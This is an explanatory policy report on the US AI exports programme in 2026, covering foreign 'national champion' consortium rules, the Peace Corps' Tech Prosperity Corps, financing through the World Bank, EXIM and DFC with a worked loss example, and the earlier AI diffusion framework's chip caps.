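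Cohere develops language models and belongs to a package led by AMD. In late October, the Canadian government committed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company, alongside private investors including Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz Group, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The investment makes it less likely that American owners hold the 51 percent that the test for models requires. So if Cohere supplies a closed model, AMD's package probably depends on an exception and can offer that model only in Canada. If Cohere instead supplies an open-weight model and a qualifying American company deploys it, the consortium could sell more widely, and Cohere would not need national champion status.

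NTT, a telecommunications group that also runs data centres and installs computer systems for other companies, could fill more roles than Cohere. It could supply applications or security in any allied market, or part of the hardware layer as long as another member supplied more. It could be the largest hardware supplier only in a package for Japan.

Some foreign companies supply parts of the stack without belonging to a consortium. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's AI chips, and index.vn's *US allows foreign companies to participate in AI export program* suggested in April that they might become National Champion Enterprises. Neither needs that status to keep selling memory to Nvidia. To obtain it, one of them would have to be the largest hardware supplier in a package for South Korea, which is a different business from making a component.

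### American "national champions"

In November the press began to use almost the same name for American companies. The Wall Street Journal reported on 15 November that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was to present the list, perhaps within a week, according to Stan's (2026) summary of the story, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'* reported that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

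Commerce announced its 33 consortia the next day and did not use the term. The Journal was probably describing this selection, since the timing, the official in charge and the stated aim of competing with Chinese companies all match. But three days after the announcement, Stan wrote that the list of American champions was still to come.

Under the April rule, only foreign companies can be National Champion Enterprises, which excludes all the American companies in the Journal's report. Readers can take a description of Nvidia as a "national champion" to mean that Washington wants to help it sell abroad. HUMAIN would be a National Champion Enterprise if Commerce allowed it to take a leading part in a package for Saudi Arabia.

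### Partners or junior partners?

Matthew Rose makes the best case for the initiative in *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that allied governments need not choose between their own champions and the American offer, because "the full-stack doesn't have to be all-American to count". A consortium can use the best technology from any trusted country, and the local company gets a place in a large project it could not have financed or equipped alone. Rose is head of corporate and government affairs at Snowflake, an American data company that went on to lead one of the selected packages, so he was also arguing for his employer's interests.

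His examples are a German cybersecurity company, a Japanese manufacturer of data centres and a British cloud provider. The provision that lets them in as national champions is in the April notice, not the executive order as he says, and two of the three would seldom need it. The German company can join as an ordinary member and sell in any allied country, and so can the Japanese one if someone else supplies more of the hardware. The British provider would need an exception to be the largest hardware supplier, and could get one only in the United Kingdom. His argument is therefore stronger for companies that make parts of a stack than for those that want to provide its core.

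Rose also argues that local companies can expect work because a hospital that buys a diagnostic system will get nothing from it without labelled data, trained clinicians and a connection to its existing records. People who know the local language and hospitals are well placed to do much of this work. The April rules allow local companies to do it as consortium members or subcontractors.

GPPi makes the clearest opposing case, warning that the programme could "more deeply enmesh national champions in US-dominated supply chains". A champion's product would run on American hardware, reach customers through an American-led consortium and depend on American export policy. HUMAIN has already experienced this dependence on export policy. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved HUMAIN and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to each buy the equivalent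 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. HUMAIN can build data centres without Washington's permission, but it needs that permission to fill them with the best American chips. GPPi also fears that the United States could require buyers of such restricted items to buy American technology throughout the stack, which would take business away from local suppliers of the other layers.

Rose's own argument gives some support to this. He tells American companies to hurry because a country's choice of vendor becomes "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". If he is right, a local developer that has adapted its model to an American package will also find it hard to switch.

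For companies that already compete internationally, the initiative looks like a reasonable deal. GPPi itself thinks it could help SAP, Siemens and Nokia win projects around the world, and they could benefit without being the main supplier of hardware or models. The terms are worse for model developers. Training a model costs much the same whether one country uses it or fifty, so a developer needs many customers to recover the expense. The rule gives a foreign developer American backing in only one country, while its American competitors can have it everywhere. Backing in one country is still better than none, and the eligibility rules do not stop a champion from selling elsewhere on its own or working with other partners outside the package.

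Cohere may be in the best position to use the arrangement without relying on it. It presents itself as a sovereign alternative to American AI providers. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* that the company had a surge of enquiries when Washington restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Cohere now has a large commitment from its own government and a place in an American package. A developer without a government willing to invest on that scale would have less to fall back on if its American partners dropped it or Commerce refused the exception.

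## What would the Tech Corps do, and has it sent anyone?

The Tech Corps, now officially the Tech Prosperity Corps, is meant to help people in developing countries use American AI once their country has bought it. Its volunteers would work in places such as hospitals, schools and farm advisory offices. By early December 2026, more than nine months after the announcement, there was no public sign that any volunteers had left the United States.

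### Who can join, and on what terms

Volunteers must be American citizens over 18 who can pass the Peace Corps' medical and legal checks. According to the Peace Corps' *Tech Prosperity Corps* page, they also need an associate's or bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or comparable work experience. They must have "foundational technical skills" and an interest in how the parts of an AI stack work, but they don't need to have studied computer science, so a biology graduate who is good with data might qualify.

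A typical posting lasts 12 to 27 months. Volunteers spend the first three months training in the host country, which leaves nine months to two years for work. They get housing, health care and a living stipend instead of a salary, and a final payment based on how many months they served. Afterwards they can apply for jobs with the companies whose applications they helped introduce, one of several career options the agency mentions.

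Experienced professionals can take part from home for 5 to 15 hours a week, mentoring people and supporting projects abroad. They would join through the Virtual Service Pilot, which the Peace Corps started in 2020 after evacuating its volunteers worldwide. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the agency describes these participants as private citizens donating their services, not as Peace Corps Volunteers. The government could meet part of its target of 5,000 "volunteers and advisers" over five years with people who never go abroad.

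Technology professionals at partner companies would mentor the volunteers, though the recruitment page does not list those companies. Forward-deployed engineers, whom a software vendor sends to work at a customer's site, might also mentor them.

### Volunteers come with a purchase

A country can get Tech Corps volunteers only if it already hosts the Peace Corps, buys AI through the American AI Exports Program, and asks for help putting that AI to use.

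The first condition limits the Tech Corps to about 60 countries. The Peace Corps works in developing countries, so a Japanese hospital that bought an American package would get no volunteers. South Africa will also become ineligible. The Congressional Research Service's *The Peace Corps* (2026) reports that the agency is closing its programme there under an executive order that ends aid to the country.

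Unlike the agency's earlier technology volunteers, who taught general digital skills, Tech Corps volunteers would support particular American products that a country had bought. Roth (2026), in *The Peace Corps is recruiting volunteers to sell AI to developing nations*, an article for The Verge, gives examples of the earlier work: teaching science and technology to girls in Zambia, Thailand and Albania, and training people in communication technology in Vanuatu. Kelsey Quinn, an analyst at the New Lines Institute, a think tank, told Roth that the "commercial structure" was the unusual part.

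A country that hosts the Peace Corps can ask for Tech Corps volunteers only if it buys a designated American package. A country that instead adapts a free model to transcribe conversations between doctors and patients, or buys the package's transcription application directly from its American developer, does not qualify, even if its hospitals have less technical help than those of a neighbour that bought the package. It could still request ordinary Peace Corps volunteers, and the agency plans to make more use of AI tools in its existing health, education and farming work.

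The number of placements therefore depends on sales to countries where the Peace Corps already works. Even a large deal with a Gulf state would create no placements, because the Peace Corps does not work there.

### From the contract to the clinic

In the agency's hospital example, the country buys the transcription tool described earlier, a tool that reviews the transcripts to inform clinical decisions, and a platform for administration and patient services.

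After the purchase, the government asks for volunteers, and its ministries help decide where they go. Peace Corps staff in the country then design a project with a particular hospital and check that the volunteers will have somewhere safe to live. In the agency's traditional programme, each volunteer also has a counterpart, a local person who introduces them to the community.

The Peace Corps lists four tasks for volunteers at the hospital: fitting the system into existing routines, training medical and administrative staff, developing rules on data and privacy, and helping customise the system for the local language. A volunteer might start by watching how a nurse currently records a visit. If consultations happen in a crowded corridor, the recordings will be noisy. If doctors and patients switch between two languages, the draft notes may leave out part of what a patient said. The volunteer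 could collect examples of such errors and send them to the vendor, or work with staff on a glossary of local terms for symptoms.

A hospital manager and probably a lawyer also have to decide how to ask patients for consent, who may listen to the recordings, when to delete them, and what doctors should do when the connection fails. A volunteer with a new engineering degree can draft these procedures but should not have the final say on them. The volunteer also cannot judge whether an AI-written note is medically safe, so the doctor still has to read it.

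If all goes well, the volunteer has little left to do by the end of the posting, because new nurses learn the system from their colleagues and someone on the hospital's staff knows whom to call when it breaks.

### What a volunteer could add to a vendor's engineers

A vendor's engineer knows the product better than any volunteer and can get the company to change it. But the engineer's time is expensive, so the company has good reason to spend it on large customers. A national health ministry might get a team of engineers for the first few months, while a district clinic might get only a manual and the number of a support line.

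The Peace Corps is used to working in places like that clinic. The Congressional Research Service reports that 79 percent of volunteers serve in rural towns, in villages or on outer islands. A volunteer who lives there for two years and has learned the language could train new staff after the first group leaves, or notice that nurses have gone back to paper and find out why. An engineer on a short visit would probably miss the return to paper, and it would not show up in the sales figures.

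The advantage is smaller on a 12-month posting, and local people may have more of it. CorpsAfrica, founded by a former Peace Corps volunteer, recruits young Africans to work on small projects in their own countries. Peace Corps Connect reports that CorpsAfrica has placed more than 1,700 volunteers in 11 countries and that host communities pay a quarter of each project's budget. A local installer would also still be there after a volunteer went home. The Tech Corps would be most useful where nobody local has the skills yet, provided its volunteers train people to take over.

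American companies also pay for this kind of help themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a $150 million programme to place 1,000 fellows with US nonprofits for a year. *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026) reported that at least 400 host organisations would each get a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits. Each fellow earns $85,000, according to *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* (Constantin, 2026). Like the Tech Corps, the programme promotes a commercial product, but Anthropic, the company that benefits, pays for it and has its name on it. In the Tech Corps, the volunteer gives up a salary and the public pays at least part of the cost.

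### The timetable and the record

The Peace Corps expected to announce the first openings "as early as Spring 2026" and to have volunteers at work as early as that autumn. Both dates depended on the exports programme's first sales, and Commerce did not designate any packages until November.

In June the recruitment page offered only a mailing list. Applications were to open once the agency had identified the first placements. On 2 December, *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies* (Cravens, 2026) still described the corps as a plan.

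Several of the targets come from an unnamed US official quoted in *US mulls sending graduates abroad to boost countries' reliance on American technology*, Lowenkron and Eastland's Bloomberg article from the day of the announcement.

| | Target or plan | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First openings | As early as spring 2026 | None announced |
| First volunteers at work | As early as autumn 2026 | None announced |
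| Size of first cohort | 500 | No figures for applicants or recruits |
| Five-year total | Up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers | No count |
| Countries | Peace Corps hosts that buy through the exports programme | None named |
| Money | Partly from corporations and charities | No separate budget and no donors named |

Even with an immediate sale in November, volunteers would not have started work quickly. The Peace Corps says applicants typically wait 6 to 12 months between applying and leaving. Someone who applied in mid-November 2026 would leave between May and November 2027, train for three months, and start work between August 2027 and February 2028. The agency could shorten the wait by recruiting from its mailing list in advance, and remote advisers could begin sooner. But it told Congress that volunteers would play "a key role in last-mile adoption" of the AI exports in fiscal 2027,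 which ends on 30 September 2027. On the usual schedule, the first arrivals would have worked for about six weeks by then.

The same budget request, for $430.5 million, has no line for the Tech Corps. Congress gave the Peace Corps $430.5 million for fiscal 2025, and the agency ended that year with 3,322 volunteers, or about $130,000 for each. As a rough estimate, 500 more volunteers at that average would cost $65 million a year. The real figure should be lower, because the agency already has offices and medical staff in its host countries, but it would still be a large addition to a budget that Congress cut to $410.5 million in 2026. Corporate and charitable money might cover some of it. The budget table's line for offsets from external funds falls from $5 million in 2026 to nothing in 2027, though donations to the corps might appear elsewhere in the accounts.

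Recruiting volunteers may be as hard as funding the program. The first cohort would equal 15 percent of the Peace Corps' current volunteer force, which is about half as large as it was before the pandemic. The agency had forecast 4,590 volunteers for 2025 but fell well short, and it has since cut 40 percent of its staff in the United States. Most staff have said that recruitment shortfalls damaged relationships with local partners, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency wants 8,000 volunteers by 2030, and technical graduates might be a new source of recruits, but they also have other offers, including paid ones like Anthropic's.

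### Helping or selling?

Roth called the recruits "de facto Silicon Valley salespeople" and argued that the corps threatens the agency's original mission. The Atlantic returned to the subject in December with an article that Cravens summarised and endorsed. The article acknowledged that Peace Corps volunteers had helped communities adopt technology before. Cravens, who writes about volunteering and has worked on development technology projects, agrees, but calls the new corps "corporate shilling" because only countries that buy from government-endorsed companies can have the volunteers. She also objects to the products because she considers them unreliable and likely to weaken people's writing and research skills.

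In the hospital example, volunteers are closer to customer support than to "salespeople," because the ministry has signed the contract before they arrive. Their work still benefits the vendor commercially, since a hospital that uses a system every day is more likely to renew the contract. It also helps the hospital, because without it the ministry might pay for software that nobody uses.

The word fits the agency's school example better. In that example, volunteers help an education ministry find gaps that AI tools could fill, "informing the applications procured". They would advise a government on what to buy while serving in a corps that exists to support American products, and their mentor might come from a company that sells them. A good adviser might conclude that the schools need textbooks or electricity first, or that a cheaper foreign tool would do. The Peace Corps does not explain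 on its recruitment page whether a volunteer could recommend either.

The unnamed official told Lowenkron and Eastland that the aim was to steer countries away from Chinese technology, which supports the critics. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side on policy, said the corps focuses on exporting American products, "not necessarily partner country development". It linked this to a wider question about the Peace Corps' independence from foreign policy. By July, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau was also acting director of the Peace Corps. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state when the agency was founded, had warned that making it an instrument of foreign policy "would rob it of its contribution to foreign policy", because communities would trust the volunteers less.

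Roth's article includes no reply from the Peace Corps. When the agency launched the corps, Richard Swarttz, then acting director of the Peace Corps, said that volunteers had been exchanging skills with communities since 1961 and that the new ones would use American AI to widen access to opportunity. The agency also argued that adoption is the main bottleneck to economic benefits from AI. That is a reasonable argument for sending people to help, but it applies equally to a clinic using a free model or a European one, so it does not justify the purchase condition.

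The National Peace Corps Association, an independent nonprofit for current and former volunteers, was cautious. Its president, Carla Brown, said the association understood that traditional service would "stay on course" and that the Tech Corps would be an additional opportunity. She promised to monitor its progress, challenges and impact, but did not address the commercial tie. By mid-year the association's magazine was presenting the Tech Corps as part of the Peace Corps' continuing legacy.

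Some sceptics question whether the corps would achieve even the administration's own aims. Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign told The Dispatch, in comments reproduced in MIT FutureTech's *The U.S. Launches a Peace Corps for AI to Compete With China* (2026), that Chinese companies had spent more than a decade building local connections and consumer trust in emerging markets. Quinn told Roth that Chinese models are gaining ground because they are cheaper and can run on local infrastructure. Volunteers can do little about the price of American packages or the infrastructure available locally.

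The Peace Corps has built up local connections over 65 years. They are probably the strongest thing it could bring to the exports programme, but the commercial tie puts them at risk. Quinn thinks the tie, together with recent cuts to American aid, could make governments suspicious and lead them to split their purchases among suppliers from several countries. A ministry that wanted the help without the sales advice could choose its applications first and request volunteers afterwards.

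## Where would the money come from?

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) named two obstacles that developing countries face in addition to those in richer ones. They are short of technical skills, which the Tech Corps would address, and of money. He did not estimate what a buyer would pay. His only figure for infrastructure was the nearly $700 billion that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on it in 2026.

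A modest AI data centre costs far less than that but is still a large purchase for a poor country. Industry estimates in 2025 ranged from about $35 million to $60 million per megawatt of capacity, fully equipped, with chips and servers making up more than half. At $50 million per megawatt, a two-megawatt site with several hundred advanced accelerators would cost $100 million, and the 100-megawatt first phase of HUMAIN's venture with AMD in Saudi Arabia would cost about $5 billion. A country that only wants to run existing models can spend close to the $100 million and avoid building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them, which the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls the "hardest and most expensive path".

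### The World Bank fund

The February announcement did not give the fund's name, size, legal form, donors or opening date. Officials also gave different accounts of its purpose. The White House said it would address barriers to adopting AI in general, which could include poor internet connections or a lack of training. Kratsios said it would help developing countries finance imports of the American stack.

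The fund is hard to trace after that. The U.S. Treasury's *International Programs Congressional Budget Justification FY 2027* lists the contributions the department wants to make to the World Bank and other international lenders in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and none is for an AI fund. *Statement by Scott Bessent* (2026), the treasury secretary's April statement to the Bank's ministerial committee, sets out what the United States expected of the Bank, from more gas projects to closer attention to critical minerals, but does not mention AI or the fund. IISD's *World Bank, IMF Spring Meetings Focus on Jobs, Deepen MDB Collaboration* (2026) does not include the fund among the announcements from that month's World Bank and International Monetary Fund (IMF) meetings. None of these documents shows a contribution to the fund or a project it has financed.

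That does not prove the Treasury has dropped the idea. The department has a flexible budget line, Treasury International Assistance Programs, that can pay into trust funds run by the World Bank, and "emerging technologies" are among its suggested uses. Congress put $75 million into the line for fiscal 2026, so the Treasury could have started a small AI fund without asking for a separate item. For 2027 it requested only $32.3 million, about a third of the cost of one $100 million data centre, and that money also has to cover needs such as energy projects and disaster insurance.

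The money would support more lending if it were used for loan guarantees, because an agency needs an appropriation only for a guarantee's expected cost, not the full loan. Under authority that Congress granted in 2024 and 2025, the U.S. Treasury used $31 million to support $3 billion of guarantees with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. At the same ratio, $32.3 million would support about $3.1 billion. But Congress would have to restore the authority, guarantees for riskier borrowers would use up the money faster, and the countries would still have to repay the loans.

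An AI fund might also conflict with the Treasury's other demands. Bessent wanted the Bank to direct more resources to the poorest countries and stay out of work that private companies could do alone. In October, he again called for a return to core missions, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Computing power for rural clinics in a poor country could meet those tests, but a commercial data centre in the capital of a middle-income country probably would not.

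Countries can already borrow from the World Bank for digital projects. The Bank's *Digital and AI* (2026) reports a digital lending portfolio of $6 billion across more than 60 projects, an average of somewhat under $100 million each. A government could propose an AI project for such a loan without waiting for the American fund, but it would have to follow the Bank's purchasing rules.

### Could World Bank money be reserved for American products?

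The World Bank could not require a borrower to spend an ordinary loan on American AI, because its founding articles forbid it to make borrowers spend loans in any particular member country. Borrowers also usually award large contracts through international competition. A separate fund might have different terms, depending on what the Treasury and the Bank agreed, but neither the February announcement nor the Treasury's budget request specifies any.

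The U.S. Treasury asked Congress to have American representatives at the development banks press for procurement reforms "that result in U.S. firms winning more procurement contracts". The main reform is to judge competing bids on quality as well as price. The Asian Development Bank already gives quality criteria a weight of 50 percent in most of its international procurement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the World Bank to make quality-based methods mandatory for more contracts and to examine bids from state-owned companies more closely.

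Suppose an American consortium bids $100 million for a data centre and a Chinese company bids $80 million. The Chinese bid gets 100 points for price because it is the lowest, and the American bid gets 80 because the lowest price is 80 percent of its own. Evaluators then give the American bid 90 points for quality and the Chinese bid 60. If quality counts for 30 percent of the score and price for the rest, the Chinese company wins by 88 points to 83. If quality counts for half, the American consortium wins by 85 to 80. The borrower then pays $20 million more, which makes sense only if the better system saves that much or has other benefits worth the difference, such as security.

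Giving more weight to quality therefore helps American suppliers only where their offer is better, or where the evaluators believe it is. It would not help much in a tender for a simple transcription service that several companies can provide equally well.

### Loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has published more about its AI financing than the other agencies have. It mainly helps foreign buyers by lending to them directly, insuring exporters or lenders against non-payment, or guaranteeing a commercial bank's loan, so that the bank gets its money back if the buyer defaults. EXIM offers insurance and guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones.

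EXIM started an AI initiative, ExportAI, on 21 May 2026 and has since renamed it ExportSI. Its board was due to vote that day on a framework for backing US AI exports, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026). EXIM (2026) said the initiative would unlock "potentially billions in financing", but did not set aside a specific sum.

The most useful change concerns foreign parts. EXIM exists to support American jobs, so it normally wants a high share of American content in what it finances. EXIM's *Sub-51% U.S. Content Criteria*, an older page about exports in strategic fields, says that if a deal has less than 51 percent American content, the exporter must meet at least one of seven further tests and explain how the deal would expand its American workforce over the next three to five years.

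EXIM has loosened its content requirements for AI technology that the Commerce Department has designated, and can now count some foreign content towards the amount it finances. In EXIM's example, this raises its support by about a third, or more than $80 million. Exporters can also replace a detailed content certification with a simpler statement. These terms may make designation worth more at EXIM than the priority referral alone, especially for a package with many accelerators made in Taiwan. But EXIM does not explain whether every product in a designated package counts as designated technology.

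EXIM could lend about $100 billion more before reaching its legal ceiling. The ceiling is $135 billion of outstanding loans, of which about $34.1 billion is in use, according to an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited in The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. But EXIM authorised only $5.1 billion of medium- and long-term export credit in 2025, according to its *2025 Competitiveness Report* (2026). At that pace it would take about 20 years to reach the ceiling, even with no repayments. A shortage of buyers who can repay is more likely to limit lending than the ceiling is. A single project the size of HUMAIN's first phase would need almost as much credit as EXIM authorised in 2025.

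There is some evidence that EXIM can finance software and cloud services as well as machines. Its support for service exports of all kinds rose from $647 million in 2024 to $2.34 billion in 2025.

A more immediate problem is that the bank's charter expires on 31 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Born to Finance the Soviets, Built to Fight China*, 2026). On 1 December, Congress still had to decide whether to extend it or let the bank close (Fitzgerald, *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*, 2026). A day earlier, *Reauthorizing EXIM to Build Jobs in the United States and Africa* (Stanley, 2026) had urged Congress to use the renewal to strengthen trade and investment with African countries. When the charter lapsed in 2015, EXIM could manage its existing loans but could not approve new ones for five months. Another lapse would delay AI deals just as the first designated consortia look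 for finance.

### What the other agencies can offer

The February announcement also promised programmes at five other agencies.

| Agency | What it can provide | Main limit for a data centre project | AI programme announced in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) | Loans, guarantees, equity and political risk insurance | The project has to repay the loan or earn a return | Yes, with no size or terms |
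| Trade and Development Agency | Grants for feasibility studies and technical assistance | Pays for preparation, not for the data centre | Yes, with no size or terms |
| Millennium Challenge Corporation | Grants | Only poorer countries that pass its tests of good government qualify | Yes, with no size or terms |
| State Department | Programme funds | The AI money is for smartphones in the Indo-Pacific | Yes, $200 million |
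| Small Business Administration | Finance for small American companies | Helps the supplier, not the foreign buyer | Yes, with no size or terms |

DFC can take a different kind of risk from EXIM by buying a share of a data centre company. The company then has no fixed repayments to make on that money, and DFC earns a return only if the business does well. This suits a new data centre that will take a few years to find customers. DFC also offers political risk insurance, which covers investors against events such as expropriation or war, but not against losses because too few customers, such as hospitals, signed up.

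A feasibility study from the Trade and Development Agency may cost little compared with the project itself, but it can save a country from a bad purchase. The study might show that the local grid cannot reliably supply two megawatts, or that hospitals would be better off renting computing power. Because the agency pays for studies that prepare projects for American suppliers, a ministry would still want an independent check of any recommendation to buy.

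A data centre would not solve the main problem for many people in poor countries. The World Bank counts 2.2 billion people who do not use the internet, mainly because they cannot afford data or devices. The State Department's smartphone programme, Edge AI, addresses that problem more directly than a loan for servers would. Millennium Challenge grants could help where people lack electricity, as the agency has often paid for power projects. Kratsios did not link any of this work to the AI announcement in the details he gave.

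### Who loses if a $100 million project fails?

The following project and its figures are invented. A company in a developing country builds a two-megawatt data centre and rents computing power to the health ministry, which uses it for the hospital transcription system described earlier. American chips, servers and software cost $60 million. The building, the power supply, local work and a feasibility study cost another $40 million.

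A commercial bank lends $51 million to cover 85 percent of the price of the American products, and EXIM guarantees the loan. DFC lends $20 million and buys $10 million of shares. An American cloud company invests $8 million, and a local investor invests $10 million. The American company also buys political risk insurance from DFC. The Trade and Development Agency pays $1 million for the study.

In the first year, before the company has repaid any of its loans, the ministry runs short of money and stops paying rent, and the company defaults. The lenders sell the site and equipment for $30 million and divide the money in proportion to what each is owed.

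| Source of money | Paid in ($ million) | Recovered | Lost | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan with EXIM guarantee | 51 | 21.5 | 29.5 | EXIM |
| DFC loan | 20 | 8.5 | 11.5 | DFC |
| DFC shares | 10 | 0 | 10 | DFC |
| American cloud company's shares | 8 | 0 | 8 | The company, unless its insurance covers the cause |
| Local investor's shares | 10 | 0 | 10 | The investor |
| Feasibility grant | 1 | 0 | 1 | Trade and Development Agency |
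| Total | 100 | 30 | 70 | |

US agencies bear $52 million of the $70 million loss. The commercial bank loses nothing, because EXIM repays it, and the companies that supplied the equipment received their money on delivery. Export credit is supposed to work this way, since few private banks would take such a risk alone. But the company selling the chips therefore has less reason than EXIM to worry about whether the ministry can pay.

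If the country's finance ministry had guaranteed both loans, it would owe the lenders the missing $41 million, and the country's taxpayers would have to cover it. If the government could not pay, it might ask to restructure its debts. The United States negotiates such requests with other creditor governments through the Paris Club and a similar G20 arrangement that includes China. The U.S. Treasury requested $52 million for 2027 to cover the cost, across all countries, of restructuring debts owed to American agencies, including EXIM and DFC.

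### Why a referral is not a loan

After a referral, EXIM or DFC still has to decide whether the buyer will repay. The lender learns little about the health ministry's finances from the designation, because Commerce examines the package and may have done so before the hospital project existed. EXIM promises faster processing for approved AI technology but still requires its usual "reasonable assurance of repayment".

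An exporter or borrower can ask EXIM for a letter of interest during bidding or negotiations, to show that finance might be available. EXIM describes the letter as a sign that the bank is willing to consider the deal, subject to further review and a formal application, so even a favourable letter may not be a commitment.

For the hospital project, a lender would probably want to see the ministry's signed contract, evidence that its budget covers the rent, and an electricity agreement. It would also want to know whether the accelerators need an export licence, because the data centre cannot earn anything without them. A designated package could still fail on any of these points. EXIM and DFC also serve exporters and investors outside the programme, so an undesignated package with a reliable customer could get a loan.

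### Debt for chips that age quickly

A data centre's building may last for decades, but newer chips can make its accelerators uncompetitive within a few years. Suppose the project company in the example repays the bank's $51 million in equal yearly amounts over ten years. After five years it still owes $25.5 million. If it needs new accelerators by then, it has to borrow for them while still paying for the old ones.

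A lender can protect itself by shortening the loan. With a five-year loan, the company would owe nothing by the time it replaced the chips, but its yearly repayments would double from $5.1 million to $10.2 million, before interest. The hospitals would have to pay higher rents or the ministry would need a subsidy. The lender could instead split the financing, with a long loan for the building and a short one for the chips, or make the company save part of its income for replacements. These methods make the real cost of the equipment visible earlier without lowering it.

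EXIM says in general terms that it will apply its normal lending standards. On its ExportSI page, it does not set a maximum repayment period for accelerators or explain how it would value used ones after a default. If the site and equipment in the example sold for $10 million after a default instead of $30 million, EXIM and DFC would lose another $20 million between them.

Aging chips are less of a danger for a hospital than they may seem, because an accelerator keeps working when a better one appears, and a transcription model that runs well on it today can keep running on it. The project company has a bigger problem if it planned to sell spare capacity to businesses, because they can compare its prices with those of a cloud company using newer, more efficient chips. A lender should therefore be more willing to offer a long loan against a long hospital contract than against hopes of commercial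 demand.

Many governments cannot easily afford a mistake. At the October 2026 meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned of a "heavy load of public debt", according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). The World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, said public money alone could not close the financing gap in developing countries. He reported that the Bank had more than tripled the private capital it mobilised in the past fiscal year, partly through guarantees. Militzer (2026), in *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs*, argues that development banks have to rethink how they finance AI in low- and middle-income countries.

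A health ministry can avoid most of the equipment risk by renting computing power from an established cloud provider, which then has to replace the chips and, if the ministry leaves, find other customers. The ministry pays for this through the provider's prices and may have to send patient data abroad. But it can start with a few hospitals, and if the transcription system disappoints, it can stop when the contract ends, with no $51 million loan to repay.

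## How does the plan relate to the repeal of the AI diffusion framework?

A country that can fund a data centre may still need American permission to get the chips for it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion framework, a rule that would have required this permission for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped how many most countries could have. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May and created the exports programme in July, so the programme may look like the framework's replacement.

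The programme promotes AI exports, which the framework limited. For 18 months after the announcement of the repeal, older and narrower controls limited them instead. On 16 November 2026, the day Commerce announced its first 33 packages, BIS issued new limits.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before Joe Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS wanted to keep the most advanced AI models, and the means of training them, away from China and other adversaries without cutting the rest of the world off from AI. Training such a model takes a very large cluster of advanced chips, so BIS reasoned that it could control large clusters and leave smaller purchases mostly alone.

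The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not restrict open-weight models or the use of American models over the internet by people abroad.

The AI diffusion framework divided countries into three groups for chip exports. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in the middle group. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 arms-embargoed countries, to which the framework added Macau.

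| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies (18 countries) | Japan, Germany, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | Local companies could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions |
| Capped countries (about 120) | India, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore | Licence for all but small orders, with a cap for each country |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | The existing strict controls, with refusal as the normal answer |

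Companies in allied countries had to agree, among other conditions, not to rent companies from outside the group enough computing power to train a frontier model. The middle group included many countries that consider themselves American allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members counted as close allies.

### The caps in numbers of chips

BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing each limit in the framework by 15,832 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

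| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | About 1,700 |
| Country cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | About 49,900 |
| Country cap after security assurances | 1,580,000,000 | About 99,800 |
| Trusted operator from a capped country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | About 40,000 |
| Trusted operator from a capped country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | About 319,900 |

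The country cap covered the whole three years. It limited the chips installed in a country, so a chip that broke down or left the country made room for another. BIS would normally approve applications up to the cap and refuse those beyond it. A government could double its country's cap by promising the United States that it would protect the chips.

Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap would have limited a country to fewer than 22,000 of them.

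Small orders needed no licence and, according to the White House at the time, did not count towards the country cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) applied the yearly limit on these orders to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. The exception did not cover purchases through distributors.

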